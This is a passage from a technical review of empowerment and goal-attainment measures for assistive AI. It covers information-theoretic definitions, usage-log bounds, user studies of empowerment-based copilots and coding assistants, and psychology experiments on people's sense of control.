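Swapping the connections does not change how much the result reveals about the button or the goal. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out what the person wanted, even though the person never gets it. The two interfaces therefore score the same on capacity, effective empowerment and goal revelation. Siddharth Reddy and colleagues noticed a similar problem in 2022 with randomly rearranged keys on an assistive interface.

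The capacity is right in the sense that the person could press the opposite button and succeed 90 per cent of the time. They would probably learn to do this quickly with only two buttons, but learning could take much longer with a hundred unlabelled controls. Capacity measures what someone could do if they knew how everything worked, so it doesn't measure whether they can understand the interface.

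### How often the measures disagree

The examples are deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues excluded both problems from their simulation of 50,000 randomly generated states, but the same state still had the highest capacity and the highest goal revelation in only 57.8 per cent of environments. The average rank correlation between the two measures within an environment was 0.75, which means they ordered about 88 per cent of pairs of states the same way.

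Capacity agreed less well with goal attainment. In this simulation, the floor ranks states in the same order as the average success rate, and its rank correlation with capacity was 0.58. Capacity therefore put about one in five pairs of states in the wrong order. Goal revelation did only slightly better. Its correlation with the floor was 0.62, and the two measures had the same best state in 41.8 per cent of environments.

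Choosing the wrong state often made little difference. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But both problems can occur in a real environment, so agreement could be much worse there.

### Adding options and trading them

What the assistant changes also affects whether capacity and attainment disagree. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) compares states by the set of futures a person could bring about from each. If one set contains the other, the person can do at least as well from the state with the larger set, whatever they want. Any measure of power that never falls when the set grows will then rank the two states consistently.

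Disagreements arise only when each state offers something the other does not. Oberman gives the example of a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can travel freely. The switches are a similar case, because the robot gives the person control of either the board or the doors. If it could enable the doors without disabling the switches, doing so would increase both empowerment and goal attainment.

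An assistant that opens a locked door without closing another is therefore less likely to keep someone from their goal than one that must choose which door to open. But this assumes that people can use their options well. For someone who makes mistakes, extra options can lower the chance of getting what they want.

### Measuring goal attainment directly

Heitzig and Potham propose measuring attainment instead of capacity. Their measure begins with a capability $C(s,g)$, the discounted probability that a person in state $s$ would reach goal $g$ if they pursued it. The capability is 1 if the goal already holds, and 0 if the interaction has ended without it. In any other state, it is the expected capability one step later, multiplied by a discount factor.

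The person's power combines the capabilities for all the goals they might have:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

If a person can reach $k$ goals with certainty and no others, their power is $\log_2 k$ bits. The exponent $\zeta$ sets how much the measure favours reliable options. When $\zeta$ is 1, four goals with a 50 per cent chance each count as much as two certain goals. Heitzig and Potham argue that $\zeta$ should be greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more, and they suggest 2. At 2, the two certain goals still give 1 bit, but the four uncertain ones give 0.

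The choice of $\zeta$ can change which state ranks higher. In the earlier comparison, a person could reach either of two rooms with certainty from one state, or any of four rooms 81 per cent of the time from the other. With $\zeta = 2$, the four-room state scores 1.39 bits and the two-room state scores 1 bit. With $\zeta = 4$, the two-room state ranks higher because the four-room state's score falls to 0.79 bits.

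The measure also accounts for human error. Suppose a noisily rational person with $\beta = 3$ chooses from a menu in which every option leads to a different result. The table uses $\zeta = 2$.

| Options on the menu | Capacity (bits) | Chance of getting what they want | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.25 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 17% | 1.51 |

Capacity always favours the longer menu. Power is highest at about $(e^\beta-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options, which is 19 in this case.

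The same reasoning can justify asking for confirmation. In another example from Heitzig and Potham, a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, and the robot's action is irreversible. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the person's capability is 0.89 if the robot obeys immediately, and 0.96 if it asks them to confirm once and starts again when the answers differ. A second confirmation lowers capability slightly because of the extra delay. A robot that used capacity instead would have no reason to ask, because capacity doesn't take the person's mistakes into account.

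The drawback to these advantages is that somebody has to choose the goals. If a robot can open either of two rooms and each counts as one goal, the rooms score the same. If the designer instead counts sitting in the second room with the lamp on and sitting there with it off as separate goals, the second room counts twice and the robot opens that one. If every setting of the seven switches counted as a goal, the useless board would score highest again. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the goals from language models trained on data about people in general, which would avoid collecting data about each individual.

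The formula also treats all goals as equally important. With $\zeta = 2$, it assigns less power to a person who has a 50 per cent chance of reaching each of two goals than to someone who has a 90 per cent chance of reaching one and a 10 per cent chance of reaching the other. But the first person is better off if the goal with the 10 per cent chance is medical treatment and the other is entertainment.

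The other drawback is the need for a model of how the person would pursue each goal. If the robot in the menu example wrongly assumed that $\beta$ was 5, it would offer 147 options, and the person would get what they wanted only 12 per cent of the time. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a convenient but inaccurate model of people or their goals could lead to "wishful thinking". Their paper is theoretical, and they leave estimation in large environments to later work. Existing estimators of empowerment have been tested more, but what they measure is less closely related to whether people reach their goals.

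### A lower bound from usage logs

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a bound that an operator could calculate from records of a system in use, without predicting how people would pursue hypothetical goals. It compares the success rate $p$ with the chance rate $q$. The success rate is the share of interactions in which people achieve the goal they were pursuing. The chance rate is the average share of all possible goals that an interaction achieves, whether or not the person wanted them. It equals the success rate we would expect if the recorded interactions were paired with goals at random.

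If all the goals are equally common, goal revelation is at least

$$d(p\,\|\,q) = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Suppose people visit a travel website to book, change, cancel or check a trip, and all four goals are equally common. Each visit achieves one of the four on average, so the chance rate is 25 per cent. If 90 per cent of visitors achieve what they came for, the bound is

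$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.25} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.75} = 1.37 \text{ bits},$$

out of a possible 2 bits. Unlike the floor in the chain, this bound allows goals to overlap. If each visit achieved two of the four goals on average, the chance rate would be 50 per cent and the same success rate would certify only 0.53 bits.

If people's goals affect the outcome only through their actions, goal revelation cannot exceed empowerment, so the lower bound on goal revelation is also a lower bound on empowerment. This condition fails if, for example, the website reads a visitor's email and cancels the trip before they do anything. The log then records a success that their actions did not cause.

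The calculation requires data on which goal each visitor was pursuing and which goals each visit achieved. Ordinary logs often omit the goal pursued, and asking visitors or inferring their goals introduces errors. The result also depends on which goals are listed and how the records are divided into interactions. With few records, the calculated value can exceed the true bound by chance.

A positive bound does not mean that people succeed. If every visit achieved one of the four goals but never the one the visitor wanted, the success rate would be zero and the bound would still be 0.42 bits. The operator therefore has to check that the success rate is above the chance rate. The success rate measures more directly whether people reach their goals, and the bound mainly corrects it for chance and converts it to bits.

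Logs also omit goals that people have stopped pursuing. If visitors learn that the website cannot cancel trips and stop trying to cancel them, the success rate may rise even though visitors can do less. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the bound for monitoring rather than training, because rewarding a system based on its own measurement would corrupt the measurement.

### Influence that people cannot perceive

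State-based empowerment includes effects that people never notice, so it can exceed the influence they perceive. Csaky (2026), in the working draft *Prediction and Empowerment*, separates the capacity to change the state from the capacity to change what the person observes. Someone who can set three switches freely can choose among eight settings, which gives them 3 bits of capacity over the state. If a display shows only how many switches are on, it has four possible readings, so their capacity over what they observe is 2 bits. With no display or other feedback, that capacity is zero.

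Csaky proves that the first capacity exceeds the second by at most the greatest uncertainty about the state that could remain after the person sees the display. A more informative display can therefore close the gap without giving the person any new influence over the switches.

A person can also reach a goal that is a state of the world, such as a particular setting of the switches, without seeing the result. But if a switch sometimes sticks, a person without feedback won't know that they need to try again.

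## What happened when assistants built on empowerment were tried with people?

Researchers have tested three systems based on empowerment, or on closely related measures, in user studies with 50 people in total. Participants using these systems landed a simulated spacecraft more often in one study and steered a cursor to its target faster in another. In the third, they preferred the system, a coding assistant, to an alternative. In two of the studies, the researchers also asked participants whether they felt in control. The average rating rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. In none of the studies did they compare each participant's estimated empowerment with the control that participant reported. Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, co-authored all three papers, and no independent group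 appears to have repeated the work.

### Variance as a stand-in for empowerment

Du and colleagues wanted a copilot that could learn while a person was playing a game, and existing estimators of empowerment were too slow for that. Instead, they used the variance proxy described earlier, which measures how widely random actions spread the final states. The assistant's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + c\,V,$$

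where $R_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary reward for the task, $V$ is the variance and $c$ is a weight that the designer chooses.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that this proxy assumes the noise is the same in every state and small compared with the effects of the actions. Otherwise, much of the variance it measures can come from noise. Suppose that in calm air, random thruster commands contribute 4 to the variance of a craft's final position and noise contributes 1. The proxy is then 5, and the capacity of the corresponding Gaussian channel is 1.16 bits. In gusty air, the commands contribute 1 and the gusts 9. The proxy doubles to 10, but the capacity falls to 0.08 bits.

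Variance also measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. If random actions lead equally often to two spots 20 metres apart, the variance is 100 and the choice is worth 1 bit. If they lead equally often to eleven spots in a row, one metre apart, the variance is only 10, although the choice is worth 3.46 bits.

To support the proxy, Du and colleagues compared its map of a pendulum's states with a known map of empowerment. Both maps peaked at the upright position and had low values where the pendulum had too little energy to swing over the top. The team compared the maps by eye and left a rigorous study of the proxy to later work.

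### Moving blocks for a simulated person

Before testing their assistant with people, Du and colleagues compared their approach with goal inference in a gridworld. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, who always tried to move straight towards a goal. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the goal was. One version of the assistant estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final states. Another used the variance proxy.

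The goal-inference assistants kept a list of candidate goals and updated the probability of each as the person moved. The table shows how often, in 100 trials, the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps, and the average number of steps when they did.

| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |
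| Infers it from two candidates, including the true goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers it from every square on the grid | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Raises the variance proxy | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference was best when the list of possible goals was short and included the true one. When it failed, the assistant had put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about what they wanted, so neither of them moved again. An assistant that raised empowerment would have moved the block away because it restricted the person's movement.

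The empowerment assistant was reliable but slower, and the proxy was slower still. In the centre of the grid, the person needed about two and a half times as many steps with the empowerment assistant as with one that knew the goal. The step counts make the goal-inference assistants look better than they were, because they leave out the trials in which the person never reached the goal.

### Landing a spacecraft

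The user study used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The player shared control with a copilot that could replace their commands. Training rewarded the copilot for landing at the right site, but it could observe only the state of the craft and the player's last 20 commands, not the site's location.

Du and colleagues compared a copilot trained with the variance bonus with one trained without it. They calculated the bonus from only ten simulated trajectories per state, so each value is a rough estimate. If the final positions were normally distributed, the estimated variance in any one direction would have a standard error of about 47 per cent of the true variance.

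The bonus also did not isolate the player's influence, because the player and the copilot steered the same craft. It measured how widely the craft could move from a given state under random commands. A copilot that overrode the player to reach a state would earn the same bonus as one that let the player steer there.

Tests with simulated pilots show that landings alone are weak evidence of human control. The bonus raised the best landing rate from 8.5 to 30.7 per cent for a pilot that chose a wrong action 30 per cent of the time. But it also raised the rate from 5.9 to 9.7 per cent for a pilot that never did anything. That pilot had no influence over the craft, so the copilot must have made all of those landings.

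Twenty people aged 21 to 49 took part. They practised for 25 games, then played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the copilots differed. The researchers counterbalanced the order because players tend to improve over time. Both copilots had already trained with a simulated pilot and kept learning from each participant.

The average landing rate was 17 per cent without the bonus and 33 per cent with it (p < 0.0001). Participants also rated their agreement with seven statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

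| Statement | Without bonus | With bonus | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control over the lander's movement | 3.6 | 4.7 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful controls from me | 5.35 | 4.5 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| The copilot did not provide enough assistance | 3.45 | 3.0 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| The copilot provided too much assistance | 3.95 | 3.15 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
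| The quality of the copilot improved over time | 5.75 | 6.25 | 0.096 | 0.672 |
| The copilot's actions made parts of the task easier | 5.55 | 6.4 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| The copilot's assistance increased my performance | 5.6 | 6.4 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

The correction is needed because seven independent tests have a 30 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 even if nothing has changed. The Bonferroni method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. After this correction, only the statement about the task being easier showed a significant difference.

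The rating for control changed by 1.1 points, more than any other, but people's answers evidently varied too much for a study of 20 participants to establish a real change. The correction is also strict, so the bonus may or may not have made people feel more in control. Even with the bonus, participants leaned slightly towards agreeing that the copilot often overrode useful commands.

Participants said the copilot with the bonus made the craft slower and more stable, but gave them less control over the side thrusters. Most could work with this, and the added stability helped them steer towards the site. When asked which copilot they preferred, participants gave an average answer of 4.9, in favour of the one with the bonus. The most common answer was 7, but the standard deviation of 2 suggests that opinions differed widely.

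The study does not show that empowerment was the source of the benefit. Du and colleagues mention older methods that stabilise a craft with hand-written rules, but they did not test their copilot against one. They present it as an advantage that their method produced stability without such rules. The outcome also depended on the weight $c$, which they chose by trying a wide range of values with simulated pilots. When the weight was too high, the copilot only hovered.

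### Learning an interface from its user

Some people control a computer or a prosthetic limb through signals with no obvious meaning, such as muscle activity or eye movements. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) describes a way to learn how an interface should respond to such signals without asking the user for labels, goals or ratings. The interface receives a command $x$ in state $s$ and takes an action that leads to state $s'$.

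One candidate objective is $I(x;s'\mid s)$, the information that the command carries about the next state. This is effective empowerment over a single step. It has the same weakness as in the earlier example of the scrambled interface: a keyboard with shuffled keys can score as highly as a normal one. Reddy and colleagues therefore added $I(s;x)$, the information that the current state carries about the command. They assume that people give less random commands when an interface is intuitive, so the state should predict their commands better. The two terms add up to

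$$I(s;x) + I(x;s'\mid s) = I\big(x;(s,s')\big) = H(x) - H(x\mid s,s').$$

The sum does not fully solve the problem of the shuffled keys. Suppose an arrow on a screen points left or right equally often, and the person has one key for each direction. If the keys work normally and the person always follows the arrow, the state predicts the command perfectly, so the added term is 1 bit and the original term is zero. If the keys are swapped and the confused person presses them at random, the added term is zero and the original term is 1 bit, so the sum is 1 bit in both cases.

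If each command has its own result, the result identifies the command and $H(x\mid s,s')$ is zero. The sum then equals $H(x)$, the variety of the person's commands, whether or not those commands are what the person needed. The objective is more useful when many commands have the same result. For example, an eye-tracking interface sorts many slightly different gaze signals into eight buttons. The sum is then higher for an interface where people look in a consistent way for each button.

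The researchers estimated the sum with a critic-based lower bound from the same family as MINE. They trained the critic for only 1,000 steps so that users would not have to wait, and calculated the bound on held-out data. They used the scores only to compare interfaces, so they did not need accurate values in bits.

Before training anything, they checked the scores against more than 540,000 time steps of recordings from earlier studies. People had used their eyes to type or to control a simulated robot arm, or had played Lunar Lander with a keyboard. The average rank correlation between the score and task performance was 0.43. Within each of the five tasks, the type of interface with the highest average score also had the best average performance, but some tasks had only two or three conditions to compare.

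In one Lunar Lander dataset, the correlation was at first strongly negative. The assistant had prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the commands' effect on the next state but gave the player more influence later in the game. When the researchers measured the effect on the final state instead, the correlation became positive. They needed the performance data to discover this, and a designer who doesn't know the user's task would have no such data. The researchers describe the choice of horizon as the main limit on how generally the method applies.

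### Twelve people and a rotated mouse

In the user study, 12 people used a mouse to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to a target, while the interface rotated the mouse's direction by a hidden angle. In one phase, they tried five random angles for ten attempts each. In the other, the program searched for the angle with the highest score, trying up to 30 angles for ten attempts each. The first five angles in the search were also random, so this phase included half-trained interfaces. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the phases.

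In under 30 minutes, the search led to much better performance than random angles. For most people, it settled near either zero, where the cursor moves in the same direction as the mouse, or 180 degrees, where it moves in the opposite direction. One participant said they handled a reversed mouse by imagining the opposite of what they normally did, and found 90 degrees the hardest. So a reversed control can work well if people learn to compensate, which the user in the earlier scrambled interface example never does.

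Across all combinations of person and angle, the rank correlation between the score and performance was 0.87. This is surprisingly high, because a rotation gives each mouse direction its own result, so the sum should depend mainly on the variety of commands. This may be because people with a difficult angle often got stuck at the edge of the screen, where many commands have the same effect. The briefly trained critic may also have learned the simple patterns of skilled users more easily, in which case the correlation was partly due to the estimator's limitations.

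Participants rated each phase on the same kind of 7-point scale as in the lander study. Average agreement with "I felt in control" was 4.08 for the random interfaces and 4.92 for the learned ones, and the rating for whether the system responded as expected rose from 4.17 to 4.75. Neither difference was significant. Participants did notice the system improving over time, and that rating rose from 3.33 to 5.83 (p < 0.01). The control rating may understate how people felt about the final interface, because the learned phase also included earlier, worse interfaces.

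The first author also trained an interface to translate his hand gestures into thruster commands for Lunar Lander. After 200 games, he usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. This shows the method can handle eight adjustable parameters instead of one, but the only user was an expert who designed the system.

*LIMIT* (2023) describes a related method that improves communication in the other direction, from the machine to the person. In an online study with 37 people, its interface helped participants infer hidden information and choose options with higher rewards. Each interaction lasted one step, and the interface didn't adapt to the participants. They rated whether the interface was intuitive and understandable, not whether they felt in control.

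### Predictable code as a stand-in for low empowerment

The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* learns to write only what the programmer would predictably have typed. The method, called Empower, takes an existing program and picks a random point in it. A language model $\hat\pi$ then estimates the probability of the text that follows. The assistant trains on the longest continuation of $i$ tokens that satisfies

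$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}\mid \text{text so far}) < \eta.$$

The threshold $\eta$ determines how much uncertainty a suggestion may contain. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a threshold of 0.32 allows two tokens and a threshold of 4 allows 26. A single token with a probability of 0.05 ends the suggestion under either threshold.

The upper bound described earlier links the method to empowerment. It guarantees that predictable text has low effective empowerment, but not that unpredictable text has high influence. The method also uses one observed continuation in place of an average over everything the programmer might have typed. It does not calculate how much influence the programmer has after accepting a suggestion.

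The language model Gemma-3-27B-it, rather than people, wrote the training programs. They were its attempts at 4,138 competitive programming problems, including failed attempts. The untrained assistant estimated how predictable the code was, so the threshold reflects what one language model can predict of another's code. This may differ from what a particular programmer would find obvious.

The researchers first tested the assistants with language models playing the programmer. The 2025 paper claims that Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192 per cent over a fine-tuned baseline. But the gains in its individual comparisons range from 31 to 191 per cent, so the average must be lower. The abstract of the version published at ICML in 2026 omits this claim and reports only the study with people.

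### Eighteen programmers

Eighteen people each worked on a Python problem, which was to simulate either a player walking on a grid with lava or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They spent 25 minutes without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

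Both assistants used the same small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was trained with Empower, using a threshold of 4. The other had no extra training and could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time. The researchers chose these two because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer them to the alternatives.

| Measure | Empower | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 14 | 4 |
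| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Participants who had to delete its work less often | 17 | 1 |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78 per cent preference for Empower had a reported p-value of 0.015. This matches a one-sided test, which checks only whether people prefer Empower. A two-sided test gives 0.031, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference in relevance was not significant.

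Empower's acceptance rate was 31 per cent higher than the baseline's in relative terms, but participants left over 90 per cent of each assistant's suggestions unused. Because the baseline made more suggestions, participants accepted about 21 from it, compared with 17 from Empower. They deleted fewer characters from Empower's suggestions, but those suggestions were about half as long. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted 22 per cent of Empower's accepted text and 16 per cent of the baseline's.

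The researchers attribute the preference to the assistant completing what is obvious and leaving decisions to the person. But people may simply like fewer and shorter interruptions. The study can't separate these explanations, because the assistants differed both in where their suggestions stopped and in how long and frequent they were. A baseline with equally short and infrequent suggestions, cut off at arbitrary points, would have tested whether stopping at decision points matters.

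The published results do not include how many participants solved their problem with each assistant, so they don't show whether Empower improved performance. The questionnaire covered relevance, deletions and enjoyment, but not control.

### Estimates and reported control

The three studies estimated different quantities, so their results cannot be combined as evidence about a single measure. Du and colleagues rewarded the spread of a craft's possible positions, Reddy and colleagues rewarded informative and consistent commands, and Empower relied on the predictability of text. None of the studies calculated the channel capacity available to a participant.

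Reddy and colleagues came closest to testing whether an estimate tracks experienced control. They had scores for each person's interfaces and the same person's ratings of how much in control they felt, but they compared the scores only with task performance. Participants rated whole phases, so each person gave only two control ratings, which would have been too few for a precise comparison.

The averages cannot replace that comparison. Suppose an assistant raises the estimate for half of the participants and the feeling of control for the other half. Both averages would rise, even though the participants whose estimates rose felt no more in control. In the lander and cursor studies, performance also improved, so people may have given higher ratings because they succeeded more often.

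There appears to be no other user study from 2026 of an assistant trained on empowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI assistants for signs that the assistants disempower users, and recommends interviews to learn how users experience this, which transcripts alone can't show.

*Control Without Control* (2026) reports people's accounts of feeling in control in two studies of assistive robots, which were not trained on empowerment. In 11 of 15 relevant responses in one study and 13 of 15 in the other, people described feeling in control when the robot appeared to respond to their actions and internal state, even without an explicit command. But a few people using a mealtime robot preferred to signal by opening their mouths, because this gave them a clear and direct way to control it.

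## Do people's own judgements of control follow the same quantity?

People tend to choose situations where their actions have more effect on what happens, and how they explore a game can resemble a search for empowerment. But they can also feel in control of an outcome that their actions do not affect, when the mutual information between actions and outcome is zero. Preferring control, exploring as if seeking it and feeling in control are different things, and most experiments measure only one of them.

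### Choosing between gambling rooms

Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, tested whether people prefer to have actions with different results. They defined instrumental divergence as the difference between the outcome distributions of the available actions, and measured it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two actions with outcome distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$, this is

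$$\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_2\,\|\,M), \qquad M=\tfrac12(P_1+P_2).$$

$M$ is the outcome distribution when the person uses both actions equally often. The formula therefore averages the divergence of each action's outcome distribution from $M$, which gives the mutual information between action and outcome when the actions are equally likely.

Twenty-four students played gamblers in a casino with four slot machines, which paid out coloured tokens. Two machines gave a green token 70 per cent of the time and a red one otherwise. The other two gave blue 70 per cent of the time and red otherwise. Before each block of six plays, the students chose between two rooms with two machines each. A room's instrumental divergence was zero if its machines were identical and 0.7 bits if they were different, because a green or blue token identifies the machine, while a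 red one is equally likely from either. The two different machines mirror each other, so equal use is also the best source distribution, and the room's one-step empowerment is also 0.7 bits. The students had practised until they could state the odds of each machine accurately.

When both rooms paid the same on average, students chose the one with different machines significantly more often than chance, and the effect was large. In a second experiment with another 24 students, one room in each pair was on "auto-play", with a computer alternating between the machines. Students favoured the room with different machines when they could play it themselves. They showed no preference between that room on auto-play and a room where they could play two identical machines themselves. Empowerment predicts this result, because the person's empowerment is zero in both rooms. The result also counts against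 the idea that students just liked a variety of tokens, since auto-play delivered the same variety.

The experiments give weaker evidence that people will pay for control, partly because the money was imaginary. In some blocks, the room with identical machines was worth \$2.30 a play, while the room with different machines was worth an average of \$1.95, with one machine worth \$2.30 and the other \$1.60. Students' choices between these rooms did not differ significantly from chance, but they clearly favoured the different machines when the identical ones were worth only \$1.60. Mistry and Liljeholm took this as a sign that students gave up money for control. But students who cared only about money could have made the same choices, because keeping to the better of the different machines would have lost them nothing in the first case and gained them 70 cents a play in the second.

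Even in the equal-pay blocks, the students may have preferred the room with two different machines because it could earn them more. The value of each colour changed every few blocks, always after they had committed to a room. With two different machines, they could switch to the one that had become more valuable. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might have been weaker, or absent, if the values had stayed fixed.

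### Certain and possible outcomes

Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025), in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, define the sense of control as readiness to collect rewards that nobody has announced yet. Their measure, degree-ℓ empowerment, takes the highest probability of reaching each possible next state with a single action, then combines these probabilities over all the states. Setting the parameter ℓ above 1 favours states that the person can reach for certain, while setting it below 1 favours having many states that they might reach.

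Suppose one room lets a person reach either of two squares with certainty. Another lets them aim for any of four squares, but half the time they stay where they are. Both rooms have a channel capacity of 1 bit, and a coin placed at random is equally easy to collect in each. A person would prefer the first room if their ℓ is above 1 and the second if it is below 1.

The experiment used 12 virtual rooms of nine squares each, with different numbers of actions and different amounts of randomness. On each of 132 trials, 71 participants chose which of two rooms they would rather be in to collect a gold coin that would appear on one of the outer squares. Degree-ℓ empowerment best explained the choices of 50 participants, a simple count of the available actions best explained those of 17, and a model with a separate value for every room best explained those of the other four. Among the 50 participants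 best explained by empowerment, ℓ was below 1 for 32 and above 1 for 18.

This spread is a problem for any single measure of control. Modirshanechi and colleagues say that previous measures, including the one Klyubin and colleagues introduced, each capture only one notion of control. The parameter ℓ has much the same role as the exponent ζ in Heitzig and Potham's measure of power. Heitzig and Potham argued for a ζ above 1, but the judgements of most of these 50 participants tended in the opposite direction.

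Participants chose between rooms knowing that the experimenter would then pick the best available action for them, so their choices show which room they thought offered better prospects, not whether they wanted to act for themselves. They also did not rate how much in control they felt. On a questionnaire about locus of control, people with a more internal locus, meaning a stronger belief that their lives depend on their own actions rather than outside forces, tended to have lower fitted values of ℓ, but Modirshanechi and colleagues call for more data on this. *An integrative framework for the human sense of control*, a fuller account, reports that the measure also predicted preferences when people prepared to avoid punishments.

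### Machines for work and for play

In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025), children and adults both preferred a controllable machine for work, but children did not show that preference when choosing a machine for play. The 80 children, aged five to ten, and 120 adults watched three machines turn a star into another star. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot. In one machine, the slot determined the size of the new star. Another produced the same size from every slot, and the third produced sizes at random.

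At the end, participants said which machine they would keep to "work to make new things", and which they would keep if given more things to play with. The table shows their choices beside the mutual information between slot and size when the three original slots are used equally often. Some of the percentages were calculated from the paper's test statistics.

| Machine | Mutual information (bits) | Children, work | Adults, work | Children, play | Adults, play |
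|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot determines size | 1.58 | 49% | 75% | 31% | 59% |
| Same size from every slot | 0 | 31% | 18% | 34% | 21% |
| Random size | 0 | 20% | 7% | 35% | 20% |

(The paper prints the share of adults who chose the random machine for work as 66.7 per cent, but this must be 6.67, because 75 per cent chose another machine.)

Yiu and colleagues call the machine that always produces the same size "purely controllable". In the sense used here, the choice of slot gives no control, and the mutual information between slot and size is zero, as it is for the random machine. Empowerment therefore predicts no preference between the two, but adults chose the predictable machine for work almost three times as often as the random one. One explanation is that people value knowing what they will get, even if they cannot change it.

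The children split their choices for play almost evenly among the three machines. Adults still favoured the controllable machine for play, but the share who chose the random one rose from 7 to 20 per cent. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially sensitive to information gain, the amount an observation teaches them, but add that the children's answers may just have been noisier.

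The participants also had to make new things with the machines, such as an extra small star, using a new slot added to each. Eighty-one per cent of the adults chose the correct slot, compared with 46 per cent of the children. These tasks show that people can recognise and use a controllable machine, but not that they value control for its own sake, because each task came with a goal.

In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, the slot on one machine determined a star's size while its brightness varied at random. On the other machine, the slot determined brightness and the size was random. Both machines had three slots, so the choice of slot carried 1.58 bits on each. When asked to make bigger things, 73 per cent of children and 80 per cent of adults chose the size machine, and similar shares chose the brightness machine to make brighter things. Most people therefore chose the machine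 that let them control the feature they had been asked to change, which the total number of bits cannot explain.

### Exploring as if seeking empowerment

The largest dataset on empowerment and human behaviour comes from the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with earth, fire, water and air, and combine two elements at a time to discover up to 720 others. For example, fire and earth make lava. Of the 259,560 possible combinations, only 3,452 work, and the game gives no external reward for finding them. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players.

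In this study, an element's empowerment is the number of different elements it can produce when combined with everything else in the game. "Human" leads to 83 others and "alien" to only one, a UFO, so making a human is more empowering than making an alien. The measure is a count rather than a channel capacity, and it includes combinations with elements the player may not have yet, so it describes an element's potential more than the player's current range of choices.

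Players do not know the full list of combinations. To approximate their intuitions, Brändle and colleagues trained neural networks to predict from the meanings of the words which combinations would work and what they would produce. They then paired each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried, and tested which measures predicted the player's choice. The main alternative to empowerment was uncertainty, a preference for elements the player had rarely used. Empowerment had a standardised effect of 0.38, and uncertainty 0.22. Players were also more likely to continue after discovering empowering elements.

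Another explanation is that players want their next combination to work. A combination that fails produces nothing, so its empowerment is zero, which makes it hard to separate wanting success from seeking empowerment. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures with other failures, empowerment still predicted behaviour, with an effect of 0.08, although this test used the true list of combinations instead of the networks' predictions. Players' habit of reusing recent elements had a much larger effect than empowerment or uncertainty, partly because the game leaves those elements on the screen. Brändle and colleagues also accept that players may set themselves goals, such as making chicken soup, which would lead to different paths through the game.

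In a further experiment, 97 participants played a smaller version of the game with ordinary element names, and another 98 played it with scrambled pictures and invented names such as "Flut". Empowerment predicted choices in the ordinary version, with an effect of 0.30, but there was no sign that players sought it in the scrambled version. The rules for combining elements were identical, so each element opened the same number of options in both versions. Players were therefore responding to the options they expected, not the true number.

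In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) compared adults, children and artificial agents in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. They considered three possible motives: empowerment, information gain and entropy (here, the variety of states a player visits). Only empowerment and entropy correlated consistently and positively with how far people progressed. But tools and materials give a player more options, so progress may raise empowerment even if the player isn't seeking empowerment.

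### Choosing what to notice

People also choose how closely to observe the world. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in 70 participants, who had to discover how changing one flask affected others. Each flask had a temperature, a colour and a weight. At every step, participants chose which property of which flask to change, and whether to see the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer readings distinguished more values but were noisier. Participants then tried to bring particular flasks to target values.

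Dai and colleagues compared ordinary empowerment with what they call representational empowerment, in which the input to the channel is a change to the person's own model of the world. In the version they measured, the output is the set of goals that the resulting model allows the person to achieve:

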